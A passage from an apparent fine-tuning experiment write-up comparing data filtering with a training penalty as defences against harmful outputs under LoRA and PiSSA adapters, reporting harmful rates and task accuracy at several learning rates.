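| PiSSA | 0.0003 | 70% | 30% | 60% | 13% |

At the shared learning rate of 0.0001, filtering is safer with plain LoRA, with a harmful rate of 6% against 10% for the penalty. With PiSSA, the penalty is safer, at 8% against 18% for filtering, and it has the lower harmful rate at all three shared learning rates tried. However, the penalty works against the components that PiSSA mainly trains, so the model learns less of the task with the penalty at each of these learning rates.

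At 60% accuracy, filtering gives a lower harmful rate than the penalty with both adapters. With plain LoRA, the rates are 6% for filtering and 10% for the penalty. With PiSSA, they are 8% for filtering, at a learning rate of 0.00003, and 13% for the penalty, at 0.0003. If the ranking had still reversed at equal accuracy across several seeds, the developer would have good evidence that the better defence depends on the adapter.
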